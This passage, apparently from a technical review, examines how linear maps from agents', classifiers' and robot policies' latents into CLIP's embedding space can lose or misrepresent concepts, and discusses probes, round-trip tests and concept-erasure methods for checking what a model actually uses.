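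Suppose one entry of a latent describes the colour of a door and varies with a standard deviation of 1. A second entry is 1 for locked doors and 0 for unlocked ones, with errors of about 0.1, so locked and unlocked doors are 10 standard deviations apart in the latent. If a map has a single output, the colour plus 0.1 times the lock, locked doors score 0.1 higher on average. But differences in colour give the scores a standard deviation of about 1, so the separation, d, falls to 0.1. In a query, a locked door would rank above an unlocked one only 53% of the time. The noise is almost entirely colour, which is also useful information.

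A linear probe trained with labels on the mapped latents can use any direction in the embedding space, so with enough labels it separates the groups at least as well as any phrase. It can't do better than the best linear probe on the original latents. Comparing both probes with the text query therefore helps to show whether a failure comes from the original latents, the map or the phrase.

| Probe on the latent | Probe on the mapped latent | Text query | Likely cause |
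|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A weighted sum of the latent's entries can't extract the concept |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The map lost the concept |
| Works | Works | Fails | The phrase points in the wrong direction |

A map can lose a distinction because the target space has too few dimensions, because the target space doesn't encode the distinction, or because the distinction has little effect on the squared error. Even if the map preserves a distinction, text queries can't find it if no phrase corresponds to it.

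The number of dimensions may matter least. Many of a latent's entries are nearly redundant, so most of the 1,536 lost directions may carry little information. If a latent has fewer entries than CLIP's embedding, the map need not lose any directions.

Text prompts are poorly suited to distinctions that captions rarely describe, such as whether a cup leans by five degrees or ten. CLIP's image embedding may encode the angle, and the mapped latent may too, but the text encoder has learned little about where to place "leaning by ten degrees". A probe trained on labelled examples can find the right direction without the text encoder.

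### A locked door and a perfect fit

R² measures how much of the target the map predicts, which is a different quantity from how much of the source it keeps. Suppose a latent has two entries, 1 or −1 for red or blue and 1 or −1 for locked or unlocked, and all four kinds of door are equally common. The target has one entry, which records only the colour. Least squares gives

W = (1, 0), b = 0

and R² is exactly 1. A locked red door, (1, 1), and an unlocked red door, (1, −1), both map to 1. The fit is perfect, and half the information in the latent is gone.

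A reverse regression, from the mapped latents to the originals, would reveal the loss. It recovers the colour but predicts 0 for every lock, so its R² is 0.5. But R² also depends on the variance of each entry. If the lock entry were 0.1 or −0.1, the reverse R² would be 0.99, even though the map loses the lock completely.

Correlations in the test images can also hide the loss, as with the branches and birds. If 80% of locked doors are red and 80% of unlocked doors are blue, colour alone is enough to tell them apart with 80% accuracy, so the distinction between locked and unlocked may seem to have survived. Comparing locked and unlocked doors of the same colour avoids this mistake.

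### Faint features and variance bias

The exact least-squares solution fits each entry of the target separately, so it doesn't fit a faint part of the target less accurately in order to fit the rest better. If the lock made a small, predictable difference to one entry of CLIP's embedding, the exact solution would reproduce that difference, given enough images.

The practical methods of fitting are less even-handed. When the latent's entries are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the weight on an entry with variance λ by

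λ / (λ + α/n)

where n is the number of images. With α/n = 0.01, an entry with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its weight and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps half.

Gradient descent has a similar effect if it stops early. With a step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight of an entry with variance λ by 1 − 2ηλ. By the time training has removed 99% of the error for an entry with variance 1, it has removed less than 5% for an entry with variance 0.01. Moayeri and colleagues report that their training converged, but the faint directions barely affect the loss, so it is a poor guide to whether those directions have converged. They rescale each encoder's latents as a whole, which preserves the differences in variance between directions. Rescaling every direction separately would remove the bias but would also amplify directions that contain only noise.

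This matters more because networks often don't give the most variance to the features they rely on most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and found that simpler or earlier-learned features accounted for more of the variance in the representation than complex or later ones, even when the network had learned all of them equally well. Methods that weight features by variance, such as principal component analysis, therefore favour the simple ones. In an agent, the colour of a wall could account for most of the variance in the latent, and whether the door is locked for very little, even if the policy depends on the lock.

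### A remembered cue

Memory is the clearest example of information that the source contains and the target lacks. In MiniGrid's memory task, the corridor looks the same whether the agent had seen a key or a ball. Suppose one entry of the agent's latent, p, describes the present frame, and another, m, is 1 if the agent saw the key and −1 if it saw the ball.

The present frame is the same in both cases, and so is its CLIP embedding. The latents (p, 1) and (p, −1) therefore have the same target, and the map with the lowest error sends them to the same point. Because m has zero covariance with p and with every entry of the target, its least-squares weight is exactly zero, however large m is and however much the policy depends on it. A multilayer map fitted to the same targets would also merge the two latents.

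The memory can still affect the map's output by accident. At the end of the corridor, the agent walks up to the object it remembers, so m helps predict what it will see there. If p describes the view only roughly, least squares gives m some weight to compensate. The query "key" could then get a raised score in the corridor, where no key is visible, and the size of the increase would depend on how imprecise p is.

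A more reliable approach is to fit a second map from the latent in the corridor to CLIP's embedding of the earlier frame, in which the cue was visible, and compare it with a map to the same target from the present frame's embedding alone. If the latent predicts the earlier frame better in held-out episodes, it carries information that the present frame lacks. Embedding a whole clip also works, but only if the clip includes the cue. GenRL's eight-frame clips would miss a cue from ten steps ago.

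Velocity is a milder case of the same problem. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) fitted nonlinear probes to the world models DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on three simple simulated tasks. Errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities, measured as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100% means the probe learned nothing useful.

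On CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright, reducing the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one raised the velocity error from 10–11% to about 130%. The velocity information in these latents therefore came from comparing frames, and a map fitted to single-image embeddings is likely to discard it.

### Digits, shapes and colours

Moayeri and colleagues tested their text queries on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, which are far simpler than ImageNet's photographs. Most encoders did only slightly better than guessing. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial images was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far less accurate than CLIP, which also did poorly.

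They suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes the digits, since it would be of little use for ImageNet. This is possible, but even a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about nine in ten of these handwritten digits right, so an encoder would have to discard a lot of information before a probe could find no difference between them. The problem could also lie in the map, which was fitted on photographs that rarely have digits as their subject, or in CLIP's concept vectors for the digits. Training one probe on labelled latents and another on the same latents after mapping would separate these explanations.

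The encoders did far better than chance on textures and on five shapes: circle, octagon, square, star and triangle. Most encoders beat CLIP on colour, but that test had only 11 images, one plain patch for each colour name. Each correct answer is worth 9 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how large the advantage is.

Yet colours were the least reliable attributes in RIVAL10's photographs. The formula for d suggests why. Plain patches differ only in colour, so δ is large and little else varies. In photographs of an orange cat, its pose, its surroundings and the colours around it vary too. Good results on isolated colours therefore don't carry over to a robot's view of a cluttered table.

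A map fitted to CLIP's embeddings can be more accurate than CLIP itself, because CLIP's errors on individual images can cancel out across the many photographs used for the fit. The map can therefore preserve a distinction that CLIP's embeddings miss for one pair of images, if they usually capture it in other images.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) describes a systematic way to find such misses, using "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images that CLIP places close together despite clear visual differences. According to *VisualScratchpad* (2026), the method selects pairs with high similarity in CLIP but low similarity in DINO, a self-supervised encoder.

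*Learning to Group and Order* (2026) attributes the disagreement to what each similarity measures. CLIP's similarity mostly reflects properties of the whole image that language describes, such as the type of object or scene, while DINO's reflects structure and local appearance. Two photographs of the same dog facing left and right might have nearly the same caption but different layouts.

Tong and colleagues built the MMVP benchmark from these pairs, covering nine visual patterns, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint. The version for CLIP-style models supplies a statement for each image, and a pair counts as correct only if the model matches both statements to the right images. Guessing would score 25%. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports a score of 12.6%, or 17 of 135 pairs, for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models.

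A model can score below chance because the same image can score higher for both statements. Let x₁ and x₂ be the image embeddings and c₁ and c₂ the text embeddings. The pair is correct only if c₁·(x₁ − x₂) is positive and c₂·(x₁ − x₂) is negative. The two statements describe similar scenes, so c₁ and c₂ share a large component. If that component gives one image a sufficiently higher score than the other, both products have the same sign and the pair fails. A text query can therefore fail even when CLIP's image embeddings differ.

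Repairs to CLIP have helped only modestly. In *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), additional training raises the scores of CLIP-style encoders to about 27–32%. Embedding models built on multimodal language models do much better, with a best average of 61.5% in *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026). Scores for individual patterns are unreliable because each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points.

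To query a robot's latents about orientation or number, it may therefore help more to change the target embedding space than to improve the linear map's fit. This is consistent with the results for the robot that chose well in a Qwen model's embedding space but failed entirely in a CLIP-style one.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that recent CLIP variants are still systematically biased towards the centre of the image. An agent's queries could therefore miss an obstacle at the edge of its view.

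CLIP-blind pairs would also be a good test of an alignment map. A researcher could pass them through DINO, map the latents into CLIP's space and check whether a labelled probe still separates the images. If the probe separates them, the map has kept a distinction that CLIP misses on those images. If the probe doesn't, a failed query on the mapped latents is no evidence that DINO lacks the distinction.

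### What agents' latents contain

A target can also contain information that the source has rightly dropped. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained four world models on robot demonstrations with moving distractors that had no effect on the task, then fitted linear probes to the models' latents. In most tasks, the distractors were two grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle. The table gives the probes' average R² over six tasks.

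| World model | What its training includes | Robot and task objects | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Reconstructing images | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| LeWorldModel | Predicting latents | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| RecWAM | Predicting compressed images and actions | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LeWAM | Predicting latents and actions | 0.80 | 0.00 |

RecWAM and LeWAM represent the task about equally well, but only RecWAM tracks the distractor boxes. These boxes are large and visible, so CLIP's embedding of each frame probably reflects them. An alignment map from RecWAM could therefore have a higher R² than one from LeWAM, even though LeWAM represents the task slightly better. When the query "grey box" fails on LeWAM's latents, the likely cause is the encoder, and changing the map would not help.

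In a cube-lifting task, Dreamer's latent held much more information about the distractors (0.81) than about the robot and the cube (0.46). One would expect this from training that rewards accurate images, because a large moving distractor box affects more pixels than a small cube. A map that favours the strongest features would therefore describe the boxes better than the robot and the cube.

Experiments on robot policies suggest that coarse concepts can survive while the details needed for action are missing. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed a small policy's vision encoder while keeping the part that generates actions fixed. With all four encoders they compared, a classifier on the policy's visual vectors identified the task with 100% accuracy. But on ten tasks that share a scene, the policy's success rate was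 95.8% with a pretrained DINOv2 encoder and 37.0% with a pretrained ResNet.

The perfect task identification is less impressive because the policy mixes the instruction into its visual vectors. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 8.6%, about chance. As with VLA-TuG, a text query on such vectors could succeed because they contain the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also compared a frozen DINOv2 encoder with one they fine-tuned together with the policy. The R² of a probe that predicted the robot's movements rose from 0.24 with the frozen encoder to 0.81 with the fine-tuned one, and average success rose from 77.2% to 97.0%. A map fitted to the original DINOv2 may therefore poorly describe a policy whose training changed DINOv2's weights, so it is safer to refit the map.

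Very coarse summaries can also hide differences between actions. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) sorted vectors from V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video encoder, into eight groups without using labels. How often each group appeared differed between contrasting types of action, but knowing a vector's group gave at most 0.12 bits of information about the type (one bit would settle a choice between two types). The full vectors may contain much more information, since eight groups can carry at most three bits.

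Finally, a world model's predicted latent may be wrong before it is mapped, and a good map would preserve the error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards even when their predicted latents differed greatly from those they computed after receiving the real frames.

### Sending the mapped latent back

The tests so far need someone to name the distinction in advance. A round-trip test asks instead whether the map has kept what the agent's own policy needs. It fits a second map from CLIP's space back to the latent space and gives the result to the policy:

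z̃ = V(Wz + b) + v

The researcher then compares the policy's action on z̃ with its action on z. For a classifier, the comparison is between predicted classes.

Suppose an agent opens unlocked doors and fetches a key for locked ones. The map from the earlier example discards whether a door is locked, so the best linear return map gives every door a lock entry of 0, halfway between locked and unlocked. The policy then treats all doors of the same colour alike and makes its original choice only half the time. Testing the policy after the round trip therefore detects a failure that could not be seen from the R² of 1.

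Overall agreement can still mislead. If the agent walks forward on 95% of steps, a policy that always walks forward would agree with it 95% of the time and get every decision at a door wrong. Measuring agreement at the steps where the agent's choice varies is more informative. Letting the agent complete whole episodes also helps, because small errors can build up.

A poor result can have causes other than information lost in the first map. The return map may be unable to rebuild the latent, as could have happened with VGG19's 4,096 entries. The policy may also respond badly to an averaged latent, such as one for a half-locked door, that it never received in training. Training a small network to predict the agent's actions directly from the mapped latents can avoid both problems. If a similar network does much better with the original latents, the first map has lost information that affects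 the actions, or at least made it harder to extract.

Another option is to keep the latent realistic by swapping the part that the round trip loses. For two situations with latents z₁ and z₂, the researcher gives the policy

z̃₁ + (z₂ − z̃₂)

In the door example, a locked red door is (1, 1) and an unlocked blue door is (−1, −1). The round trip returns (1, 0) for the red door and (−1, 0) for the blue one, which removes (0, −1) from the blue door's latent. Adding this removed part to the red door's (1, 0) gives (1, −1), an unlocked red door. Given this latent, the agent opens the door instead of fetching the key, which shows that its choice depends on something the map discards. With real latents, some swaps will produce combinations that never occur, so a researcher should compare a swap's effect with the effect of random changes of the same size.

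### Fitting the map to the model's own outputs

A map can also be trained from the start to keep a model's decisions. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) do this for image classifiers with TextUnlock. They object that fitting a classifier's latents to CLIP's embeddings amounts in practice to interpreting CLIP and ignores the classifier's own predictions. This is partly right, since what the map keeps depends on the target, but the colour test shows that the objection is overstated.

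TextUnlock replaces CLIP with a text encoder that learned from pairs of texts and no images. The steps are:

1. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector uᵢ, using the prompt "an image of a" followed by the name.
2. The frozen classifier processes an image and produces a latent and a probability oᵢ for each class.
3. A small multilayer network maps the latent to a vector f in the text encoder's space.
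4. The cosine similarity between f and each uᵢ gives a new score sᵢ.
5. Training adjusts the small network to minimise −Σᵢ oᵢ log(exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

Minimizing the loss makes the new scores match the classifier's probabilities as closely as possible, including its mistakes, so the method needs images but no labels. Afterwards, a user can compare f with any phrase.

Sammani and colleagues applied TextUnlock to 40 ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points on average. It fell from 76.1% to 75.8% for a ResNet-50 and rose slightly for a DINOv2 classifier. Accuracy depended on the size of the mapping network, and the smallest one they tried on the ResNet-50, with one hidden layer, reached 72.5%. These results therefore don't show that an affine map could preserve accuracy as well.

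Training f to preserve the predictions can erase other differences between images. The loss for an image depends on the image only through the probabilities oᵢ, so if two images have the same probabilities, f has the same best position for both. A sufficiently flexible network learns to merge them, however different their latents are. For example, if a classifier gives the same probabilities for a goldfish in a bowl and a goldfish in a pond, such a network's output won't distinguish the bowl from the pond.

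The same reasoning suggests what a text query reads. The scores are cosines, so they can't differ by much, and the best f then points roughly along Σᵢ oᵢuᵢ − ū, where ū is the average class vector. For a phrase with vector c, this gives a score proportional to

Σᵢ oᵢ(c·uᵢ) − c·ū

The score is the phrase's similarity to the names of the predicted classes, minus its average similarity to all class names. "Fins" would score high for a goldfish because the text encoder places the two words close together, whether or not the classifier's latent encodes fins.

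Some of the method's errors fit this account. For the drake, a bird, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", evidently because the text encoder associated the name with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Nothing in a photograph of a parrot suggests Tanzania, so these words must come from the class name. Sammani and colleagues point out, however, that such words contributed only about 0.01% of the prediction score and that CLIP-based methods have the same problem.

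More plausible results deserve the same suspicion. For a photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side", which Sammani and colleagues interpret as a bias the classifier learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells. But the association could also have come from the text encoder alone. A simple check is to compute the scores using only the class probabilities and the text vectors. If the same concepts rank highest, the query has added no information beyond the predicted classes.

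For an agent, the map should preserve the probabilities of its actions, which depend only on differences between the actions' scores. If a policy computes these scores as weighted sums of the latent's entries, six actions need at most five directions, which fit easily into CLIP's 512 dimensions. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes may need 999 directions, so an affine map into 512 dimensions generally can't preserve all its probabilities exactly. Policies with several layers, such as DreamerV3's actor, may also use more directions than a single-layer policy with the same number of actions.

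Action names are poor concepts, though. "Turn left" describes what the agent does and leaves out why. A map fitted only to actions would also merge a locked door with a missing key if the agent turns left in both cases. A compromise is to keep CLIP's image embeddings as targets and add a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour:

Σᵢ ‖Wzᵢ + b − xᵢ‖² + γ Σᵢ KL[ π(zᵢ) ‖ π(z̃ᵢ) ]

Here π(z) is the policy's distribution over actions, z̃ᵢ is the latent after the round trip, and γ sets the weight of the penalty.

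This would push the map to preserve information about the lock if the policy depends on it. But CLIP's embeddings of the doors don't determine where in the space that information should go, so the fit would put it wherever it increases the squared error least, perhaps in a direction whose nearest word is "wooden". To prevent this, the map could have a few extra outputs outside CLIP's space, which the return map could use but text queries would not. The number of extra outputs needed to restore the agent's behaviour would then indicate how much of the information the policy relies on is missing from the part that text queries use.

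## Whether the agent uses the concepts a query finds

Two agents could share a world model and so have the same latent for any given recording. As in the earlier door example, the latent's first entry is 1 for a red door and −1 for a blue one, and its second is 1 for a locked door and −1 for an unlocked one. The first agent's policy depends only on the lock. It fetches a key for locked doors and opens unlocked ones. The second agent's policy depends only on colour, and it fetches a key for red doors and opens blue ones.

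A text query's score is calculated from the latent, the alignment map and the concept vector. The calculation doesn't use the policy, so every query gives the same answer for both agents.

Comparing the scores with the agents' behaviour may not help either. Suppose that half the doors are locked, 80% of locked doors are red and 80% of unlocked doors are blue. The first agent then fetches a key for 80% of red doors and 20% of blue ones, even though its policy ignores colour.

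The agents differ in what they do when the colour changes but the lock doesn't. If a policy computes the score for an action as p·z, a change δ in the latent changes that score by p·δ. For the first agent, p·δ is zero whenever δ affects only the colour. A text query measures the latent along the direction Wᵀc, which the fit does not relate to p.

### Concept scores alongside predictions

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used an affine map into CLIP to check a classifier's predictions against concepts. They wrote rules such as "if the prediction is truck, wheels must score higher than ears", and tested the approach on a ResNet trained on RIVAL10. In their view, a classifier that follows this rule predicts trucks for the "right" reasons.

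Such rules are easy to check because both cosines are divided by the length of the same mapped vector. With concept vectors of length 1, "wheels scores higher than ears" means

(c_wheels − c_ears)·(Wz + b) > 0

which is a linear condition on the latent. If the classification layer is linear too, a solver can search a whole region of latents for one that breaks the rule.

How much a rule shows about whether a model uses a concept depends on which latents the rule covers. In photographs, trucks nearly always have wheels, so a classifier that ignores wheels could still follow the rule. But if the rule holds across a region where the concepts vary independently, lowering "wheels" below "ears" must change a "truck" prediction. In the door example, the rule "if the agent fetches a key, the door is red" fails for the first agent if the region includes a locked blue door.

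In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of map to determine whether a ResNet-18's mistakes came from its encoder or its classification layer. For images that the ResNet misclassified and CLIP classified correctly, they applied CLIP's zero-shot classifier to the ResNet's mapped latents. They attributed the mistake to the encoder if the result was wrong, and to the classification layer if it was right, because the latent then seemed to contain the correct class.

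This test traced about 60% of ordinary mistakes to the classification layer. For images altered slightly to fool the network, it traced about 90% of mistakes to the encoder.

The 60% may be too high. A text query for class names is in effect a second linear classifier on the same latents, and any second classifier will correct some of the first one's mistakes, especially when the top scores are close. It would help to also count the cases where the classification layer is right and the text query is wrong.

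### Erasing a concept through the map

A more direct test removes the concept and checks whether the output changes:

1. Map the latent into CLIP's space, x̂ = Wz + b.
2. Remove the concept from x̂ to get an edited vector r.
3. Map r back to the model's own space with a second fitted map, Vr + v.
4. Run the rest of the network on the result and compare its output with the original.

The simplest way to remove a concept with unit vector c from x̂ is to subtract the part of x̂ that lies along c, which leaves r = x̂ − (c·x̂)c. But this also changes the scores of related concepts. Let x̂ be (0.8, 0.6), "red" be (1, 0) and "fire engine" be (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the "red" part leaves (0, 0.6), and the score for "fire engine" falls from 0.96 to 0.48.

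*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* introduces an erasure method, Ortho, that avoids this. It finds the smallest change that sets the chosen scores to zero and keeps all the others as they were. If the columns of C are the concept vectors and t lists the desired scores, the solution is

r = x̂ − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀx̂ − t)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. In the example, r is (0, 1.2), which scores 0 for "red" and still 0.96 for "fire engine".

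The drawback is a larger edit. When two concepts' vectors have a cosine similarity of ρ, the edit is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as long as the edit from simple subtraction, which is 1.25 times for ρ = 0.6 and 2.3 times for ρ = 0.9. Keeping hundreds of related concepts fixed can require a much larger edit.

The paper also tests two existing methods. One uses SpLiCE to write the vector as a weighted sum of concepts, sets the chosen concept's weight to zero and adds up the rest. Because the sum is only approximate, this changes the vector even when it erases nothing. For VGG19, this error alone often changed the prediction, so the paper does not use this method for that network. The other method, LEACE, uses labelled examples to find the smallest affine change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept in those examples.

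### Minimal sets of concepts

Erasing one concept at a time can miss a concept that has a substitute. If either "wheels" or "headlights" is enough for a classifier to recognise a car, erasing only one does not change the prediction. The paper therefore searches for sets of concepts. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the method erases every other concept in the vocabulary. A set is necessary, in the paper's sense, if erasing it changes the prediction. The search keeps only minimal sets, from which no concept can be dropped.

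For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient. For some photographs of deer, "forest" was.

Proving that a set is sufficient would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts, which is impossible with a vocabulary of 300. The search instead does one run with all the other concepts erased, which is enough if restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. In tests that restored random concepts, this assumption held in between 53% and 99% of cases, depending on the model and images. Sufficiency is therefore approximate, but minimal necessary sets do not depend on the assumption.

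The experiments covered zero-shot CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19, on RIVAL10 and on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. The paper looked for explanations shared by groups of images with the same outcome, such as correctly classified cars. In each of the four groups in its main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets of concepts to cover all the images. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets, and the most common sets were mostly stable when a group was split in half.

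These figures leave out images whose prediction survived the erasure of the whole vocabulary, which suggests that the vocabulary lacked something the model used.

According to Gemini 3 Pro's relevance judgments, the models relied mostly on relevant concepts, often mixed with irrelevant ones. Some common sets of concepts were strange, such as "boat", "wreck", "sea" and "sausage" for ships, and "fairy" alone for satellite images of crops.

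The number of necessary sets is also a reason for caution. For correctly classified cars in ResNet-18, one search found an average of about 1,600 per image. When so many different erasures change a prediction, some probably do so because the edit is large, regardless of which concepts it targets. Stability between two halves of a group doesn't rule this out, because both halves go through the same maps and erasure method.

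The labelled probes from the paper's round-trip check also show how well an erasure works once the vector is back in the model's own space. For images with horns, they gave these scores:

| Model | Original latent | Mapped there and back | With "horns" erased | With "wings" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

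Erasing "horns" lowered the probe's score much more than erasing "wings" did, so the erasure was at least partly specific. But after the erasure, the probe still had about two thirds of the score it had after the round trip. A classifier whose prediction doesn't change after such an erasure may therefore still be using what remains of the concept. For VGG19, the round trip lowered the score more than three times as much as the erasure did.

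The results for "wheels" were less encouraging. Erasing "wheels" lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears" instead also lowered it, to 0.84. More than half of the first drop was therefore not specific to wheels.

### Starting from the decision

TEXTER instead finds which units of the latent contributed to a decision before mapping anything to CLIP. To measure a unit's contribution, Yamauchi and colleagues increase the latent from zero to its actual value in 100 steps, average how strongly the class score responds to that unit over those steps, and multiply that average by the unit's actual value. If the score is a weighted sum p·z, unit j contributes pⱼzⱼ. Colour would therefore account for all of the second agent's decision but none of the first's.

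TEXTER's synthetic images activate the six units with the largest contributions. Yamauchi and colleagues gave these images back to the classifier to check that they preserve what mattered for the prediction. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When they first split the transformer's latent into more specific features with a sparse autoencoder, the figure rose to 99%. The same step lowered it from 79% to 48% for a DINO ResNet-50.

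The main evaluation measured how well the chosen descriptions matched the synthetic images, and TEXTER beat the original text-query method with all five networks. This comparison favours TEXTER because TEXTER produced the images. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the descriptions with the original photographs, the original method did better with every network.

In a fairer test, a segmentation model marked the part of the photograph that matched each description, and the researchers gradually deleted those parts while tracking the score of the predicted class. A lower average score means the deleted parts mattered more. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.280 with TEXTER's descriptions, 0.308 with the original method's and 0.300 with descriptions picked at random from the same list. TEXTER did best with all five networks, by modest margins. The original method did about as well as random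 choice, which supports Yamauchi and colleagues' objection that querying the whole latent doesn't identify what drove the decision.

However, the deletion test checks regions rather than words. As Yamauchi and colleagues point out, "cat body" and "striped pattern" may mark the same part of a photograph, so the test can't show which concept the classifier used.

### Robots that encode one target and reach for another

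Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a large difference between what robot policies encode and what they do. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. In each scene, they changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object that the robot could see and reach. For example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket".

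| Setting | Policy | Went for the new target | Went for the original target | Completed the task with the new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% |

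Each training scene had a usual target, and the policies mostly kept going for it even when a new target was named. Yet linear probes on the internal vectors of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the new target almost perfectly on held-out examples.

The probes' accuracy is less surprising given that they are applied to the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words, where the network receives "milk" as input. The result matters for text queries for the same reason. Even if a query for "milk" succeeds on latents that contain the instruction, the robot may still pick up the ketchup.

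Language still affected the policies' behavior. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on these simulated tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks that differ in their goals. The instruction probably matters more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the vectors at the instruction's words vary more with the scene and less with the target, although the probes still identified both. From π0.5's attention, they estimated that the instruction supplied 26–28% of the input to its action generator on one simulated benchmark, about 2% on another and about 10% on the real robot. They do not claim that either finding explains the failure. Because their experiment changed the instruction rather than the latent, it shows that the new target rarely controls the action but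 does not show where in the network the target's influence is lost. Editing the target's direction at successive layers could help locate that point.

### False results from erasure

An erasure test can make it look as though the first agent uses colour when it doesn't. Suppose CLIP's embedding records only the colour of a door, so the forward map is W = (1, 0). With the 80% correlation between red and locked, the least-squares return map is V = (1, 0.6), because a door's colour partly predicts whether it is locked.

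A locked red door, (1, 1), maps to 1. Erasing the colour changes this to 0, which maps back to (0, 0). The first agent then has no information about the lock and can't choose, so the test makes it look as if colour mattered. A standard control maps the latent to the embedding space and back without erasing anything, which gives (1, 0.6). This control is necessary with maps as inaccurate as VGG19's, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because erasing colour still lowers the lock entry from 0.6 to 0.

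A better procedure adds only the change to the original latent:

z′ = z + V(r − x̂)

If nothing is erased, r equals x̂ and z′ equals z, so errors in the maps can't change the output by themselves. For the locked red door, z′ is (0, 0.4). The first agent still fetches a key, but the second no longer has the colour its choice depends on. The lock entry still drops from 1 to 0.4 because of the correlation in the return map. Fitting V on scenes where colour and lock vary independently would remove this side effect.

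The forward map can cause a similar mistake. If correlations in its fitting images make the query "bird" respond to branches, erasing "bird" also removes information about branches. A researcher can check this by erasing "bird" from the latent of a bare tree. If the output changes, the direction encodes something other than birds. Applying labelled probes for likely correlates before and after the edit shows what else it changed.

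Any large enough edit may also change the output, so a researcher should compare the erasure with random edits of the same length in the model's own space. But random edits can be too weak a control. If an agent chooses among six actions using weighted sums of its latent's entries, its choice depends on at most five directions in the latent. In a latent with 2,048 entries, a random direction has on average 5/2,048 of its squared length along those five, so a random edit will rarely change the action. Erasing unrelated concepts, with edits scaled to the same length, is a stricter control.

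Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested features of robot policies against random directions. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder and named them by comparing their activity with the robot's recorded state and movements. They then held one feature at a time at a high value while the robot ran in simulation. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move the way the feature's name indicated on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, up from at most 25%. Random directions barely moved the arm.

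In π0.5, holding a feature named for movement along +x at a high value lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas random features gave 48%. The policy clearly depended on the feature, but the effect was the opposite of the one in its name.

For example, suppose an action equals 2y − z, and y and z are almost always equal. In recordings, the action rises with z, so a probe on z predicts the action well, but raising z alone lowers it. A text query of a mapped latent could mislead in the same way, so a researcher needs to check the direction of an effect as well as its size.

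Erasure can also create latents that the agent never encounters. A door with a colour entry of 0 is neither red nor blue, and the policy may respond to it unpredictably. Changing the entry to a typical value for a blue door is safer. Another option is to use vectors from a real recording, as *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) did to test whether robot policies use the previous camera frame.

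Liao and Cao tested Octo-Small, a policy that receives the last two frames, by replacing its internal vectors for the earlier frame with those from another episode and measuring how much the action changed. Octo-Small generates actions partly at random, so even putting back an episode's own vectors produced an apparent change of about 0.15, which they subtracted. In a second test, they blocked the network's access to the earlier frame. In both tests, the earlier frame's influence disappeared by the middle of the network.

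A linear probe could predict the earlier frame with an R² of up to 0.40. But for the part of the earlier frame that the current frame didn't already predict, the R² was at most 0.02. The earlier frame had a significantly larger effect on the action only when Liao and Cao blacked out the current frame completely, not when they blurred it or hid part of it.

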